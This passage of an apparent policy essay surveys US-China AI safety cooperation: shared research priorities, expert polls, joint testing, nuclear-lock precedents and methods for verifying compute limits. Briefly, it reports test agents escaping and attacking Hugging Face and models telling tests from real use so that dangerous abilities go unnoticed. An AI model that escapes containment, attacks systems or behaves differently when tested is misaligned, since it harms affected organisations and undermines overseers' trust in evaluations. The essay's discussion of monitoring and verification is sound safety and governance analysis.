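The two countries could reduce these risks by testing separately. Each would run its own models against a copy of its own grid, then tell the other only the general procedure and the score at which it would delay a release. Neither could confirm the other's results. Early experiments suggest that a secure computing environment can keep test questions private during a test, which might allow some checking. But both sides would have to trust the environment.

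### Where official documents overlap

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects that China and the United States already describe in similar terms. In April 2024, they collected 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, most from 2023 or later. These included regulations, technical standards, company white papers, reports on new models and two draft laws by Chinese scholars. They left out international declarations because they wanted texts written mainly for domestic readers.

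The researchers read the documents in the original languages and labelled 430 passages by the risk or governance method each discussed. Two of them then separately rated the overlap on each subject and discussed their disagreements. "Strong" meant that nearly all the passages agreed, "moderate" that there was agreement but also important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different views.

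- **Strong overlap:** unreliable systems and a lack of information for users, among the risks; using AI to improve safety and consulting a wide range of people, among the methods.
- **Moderate overlap:** most other subjects, including dangerous abilities, weak cybersecurity, model tests, outside audits and watermarks.
- **Weak overlap:** privacy, liability, risk assessments, disclosure of information and a few others.

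The agreement on reliability is good news for cooperation on AI accidents, but it isn't surprising, since governments can be expected to want reliable software. The entry on dangerous abilities is more informative. CAICT, the Chinese government think tank, tested what models would say about hazardous chemicals, but classed the subject as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 executive order focused on how much AI would add to what an attacker could already do with the internet. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents might pass the first kind of test, yet fail the second because it helps a chemist with a difficult reaction without being told its purpose. Officials would miss this difference if they compared only the pass marks.

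The study has several weaknesses. Companies wrote 13 of the Chinese documents but only three of the American ones. The US executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and the analysis relies heavily on the Biden order, which Trump revoked before the paper came out. A Chinese draft standard from 2024 mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped them. The results therefore describe the spring of 2024 better than the present. The group also did not formally measure how consistently its members had marked the passages.

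Siddiqui and colleagues also suggested who should discuss what. Governments would discuss how to test models for abilities that matter to national security and how to keep strong models from non-state actors. Standards bodies would cover the reliability of commercial products and avoid national security. Companies would work on labels for AI-generated content, and scientists on using AI to make other AI systems safer. The proposal for governments is close to the agenda that Bessent announced a year later.

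### What former negotiators think is feasible

Kimmel took some topics from that study for the small expert poll of September 2026, in which former US officials were less hopeful about government talks than people from Track II and AI safety work. Both groups scored each of the 12 topics from 1 to 5 for feasibility (the chance that government talks would lead to real progress) and for value (the topic's importance for reducing serious risks from advanced AI).

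The two topics to which the former officials gave a better than even chance were nuclear risk, which already had the Lima statement behind it, and the use of new AI models to repair holes in open-source software, the freely available programs on which much of the internet runs. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics led:

- AI that helps people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
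- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The Track II group also considered the topics more urgent. The former officials' experience of failed talks probably explains part of the gap between the groups. But people also tend to choose Track II work because they believe it can succeed, so either group could be wrong.

If one of the seven former officials changed a score from 1 to 5, the officials' average would rise by almost 0.6 points, which could easily reorder a list of 12. Respondents drawn from Kimmel's contacts and referrals may also share opinions that other experts do not. Because the officials were all American, the poll is weak evidence of what Beijing would find feasible. Kimmel suggests that Washington ask the public for comments on the AI talks, as it did for a planned US-China trade board. That would at least bring in companies and scientists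 Kimmel doesn't know.

The leading topics include weapons, one of the most sensitive subjects for joint tests. Officials could still cooperate on weapons by sharing only the less sensitive parts. They could tell each other which AI abilities they test for, what result would delay a model's release and how companies that make synthetic DNA check their customers, while keeping the test questions secret. Kimmel likewise recommends starting with easy exchanges of information and moving to real technical cooperation later.

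Repairing open-source software requires even less trust. MacCarthy and Schonander describe Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic let selected organisations use its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in their systems. The project grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. But when an American engineer repairs an open-source program, a bank in Shanghai can still install the new version. A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so the bank has to install it before they exploit the flaw. Advance warning would help, but if somebody leaked it, Chinese hackers would get a head start.

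### Shared statements and shared work

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries state common views or work separately toward a common goal, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. Most of what American and Chinese AI safety experts have produced together, including the scientists' red lines, is coordination.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest example. On 26 April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss which safety research matters most. The paper sets out the results under three headings: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after release. The contributors, who took part as individuals, included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab. One came from the Beijing Academy of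 Artificial Intelligence, which the US government had blacklisted the month before.

The document compares AI safety with aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but share safety information. The comparison is a good argument for sharing accident reports, but a weaker one for sharing tests of dangerous abilities, which, unlike a report on a cracked wing, could help someone build a weapon.

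A second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, and on its last day China announced the government dialogue. The 2026 version from the Singapore AI Safety Institute lists contributors from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group. The 2025 list had included no big Chinese technology company, and ByteDance had also missed the company meetings in Geneva. The safety institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea took part, but the 2026 list names nobody from CAISI, the American testing office.

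The new version adds a fourth heading, on preparing society for failures and misuse, and a companion report with ten principles for managing AI agents. Under these principles, a company should give an agent only the access it needs, keep records that others can audit and make sure people can interrupt it. Two months later, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, although OpenAI had sent a contributor to the meeting. Experts can evidently agree on good practice long before companies follow it, and on research priorities without doing any research together.

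The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, comes closer to shared work because its writers have to produce one text. World leaders asked for it at the Bletchley summit. The second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) had over 30 writers, including Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and researchers from Stanford and MIT. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua were senior advisers.

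Governments also nominate experts to an advisory panel. China nominated Zeng Yi for the first report, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members*. China nominated someone for the second edition too, but the list for that edition does not include the United States. The US government declined to back the report, although American scientists took part.

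The report summarises existing research, so its Chinese and American contributors did not have to run an experiment or exchange unpublished data. Its findings could still help negotiators. For example, it found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed. An official who knows this will be more careful about accepting clean test results from any company, foreign or domestic. The United Nations now also has its own scientific panel. The panel's first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

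Smaller exchanges continued in 2026. China Focus reports that on 10 March researchers from the Safe AI Forum, which organises the IDAIS meetings, visited Fudan University to compare the two countries' rules for frontier models. The visit was useful but, like earlier exchanges, was limited to discussion.

Friendlier countries have run joint tests. In 2024 the American and British safety institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its release. The Singaporean and South Korean institutes have jointly tested whether AI agents can do routine work without leaking data, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute. China is not a member of the international network of such institutes, founded in November 2024, and CAISI does not seem to have published any joint test with a Chinese institute.

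The closest substitute for joint testing is for each country to run similar tests separately. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that Shanghai AI Lab's risk tests use some of the same methods as American and British ones, but that Chinese developers have not yet adopted tests for dangerous abilities systematically. Similar methods let researchers compare published results without meeting. But two laboratories can give the same model the same questions and get different scores because one allowed it more time or better tools. They would find the reason much faster by running the test together.

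University researchers collaborate more than institutes do. Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors on American AI safety papers, though most of these papers have no foreign co-author.

### The precedent of nuclear locks

The United States has helped an enemy with safety before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Americans had an interest in preventing a rogue Soviet officer from starting a war, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

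Jeffrey Ding, who earlier translated Chinese writing on AI, has studied this case alongside later American attempts to cooperate with Russia and China, some of which failed. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Ding found that complex safety technology is much harder to share, because engineers have to work closely together and each side may expose secrets. Enemies could share a simple design, but successful cooperation on complex technology required a high degree of trust.

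This suggests that researchers should publish simple AI safety methods for anyone to use. The Soviet Union could build its own locks from the American idea without installing American hardware. A Chinese company can likewise read an American paper on detecting strange behaviour in agents and write its own detector.

The comparison with nuclear locks fails in other ways. Human feedback makes a model more useful, whereas a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. The two governments controlled all their own nuclear weapons, but private companies own most frontier models and have commercial secrets to protect. Armies also guard the weapons that contain the locks, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards, so sharing a good safeguard design would not make the model safe in everyone's hands.

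### Checking promises about AI

A later Cold War project is a closer model for joint research. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. This let them compare their instruments before the governments had to rely on them. A treaty limiting the size of underground tests came into force two years later.

AI needs similar instruments. Vice President Vance has said he doesn't know whether the United States should pause dangerous AI development, because China might not pause too. Neither country can easily answer that objection without a way to check whether the other has paused.

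One approach is to count chips. Under the agreements discussed in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), governments set a threshold of computing power above which a developer could break the rules, then track the chips and inspect the sites where a developer might exceed it. This is practical because thousands of chips are harder to hide than a file. The study leaves out gaming cards and ordinary processors. It covers only technical feasibility, not whether China would let American inspectors into a data centre or the United States would let in Chinese ones.

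An inspector who has found the chips still doesn't know what they are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes taking fingerprints of all the data that enters or leaves a group of AI computers. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a much longer file. The owner can keep the file private, but if an inspector later asks to see it, the inspector can use the code to check whether the owner has changed it. The fingerprints are raw evidence, so someone still has to work out what the computers did and whether it was allowed.

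The method also does not require a processor that both sides trust, which would be hard to find. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether one of its chips had a backdoor, and American officials would be at least as suspicious of a monitoring chip from Huawei.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which deals with limits on research itself, warns that studies of verification could serve as a guide for evaders. If a paper shows that inspectors cannot detect small groups of computers, a cheat will use small groups, but inspectors also need to know what they cannot detect.

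Verification may also become harder with time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) uses game theory to model a pause in frontier AI. Because computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that secretly resumes work later can reach the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other less time to notice and respond. Each country stays in the agreement only while the cost of monitoring does not exceed its gains from cooperating. In Gan's calculations, safety research that both countries match and verify extends the agreement to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. The exact months depend on assumptions about how fast computing power grows, but it is plausible that cheaper monitoring would make a pause last longer.

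Neither government has agreed to a pause, but the tools for verifying one could also help with accidents. For example, a fingerprint of a test agent's instructions could serve as the tamper-proof record that investigators would need. The research priorities in the 2026 Singapore document include hardware that lets companies or states prove they are keeping a commitment without exposing proprietary information. American and Chinese engineers could start with a harmless agent. One team would record its instructions, and the other would try to change them without being detected.
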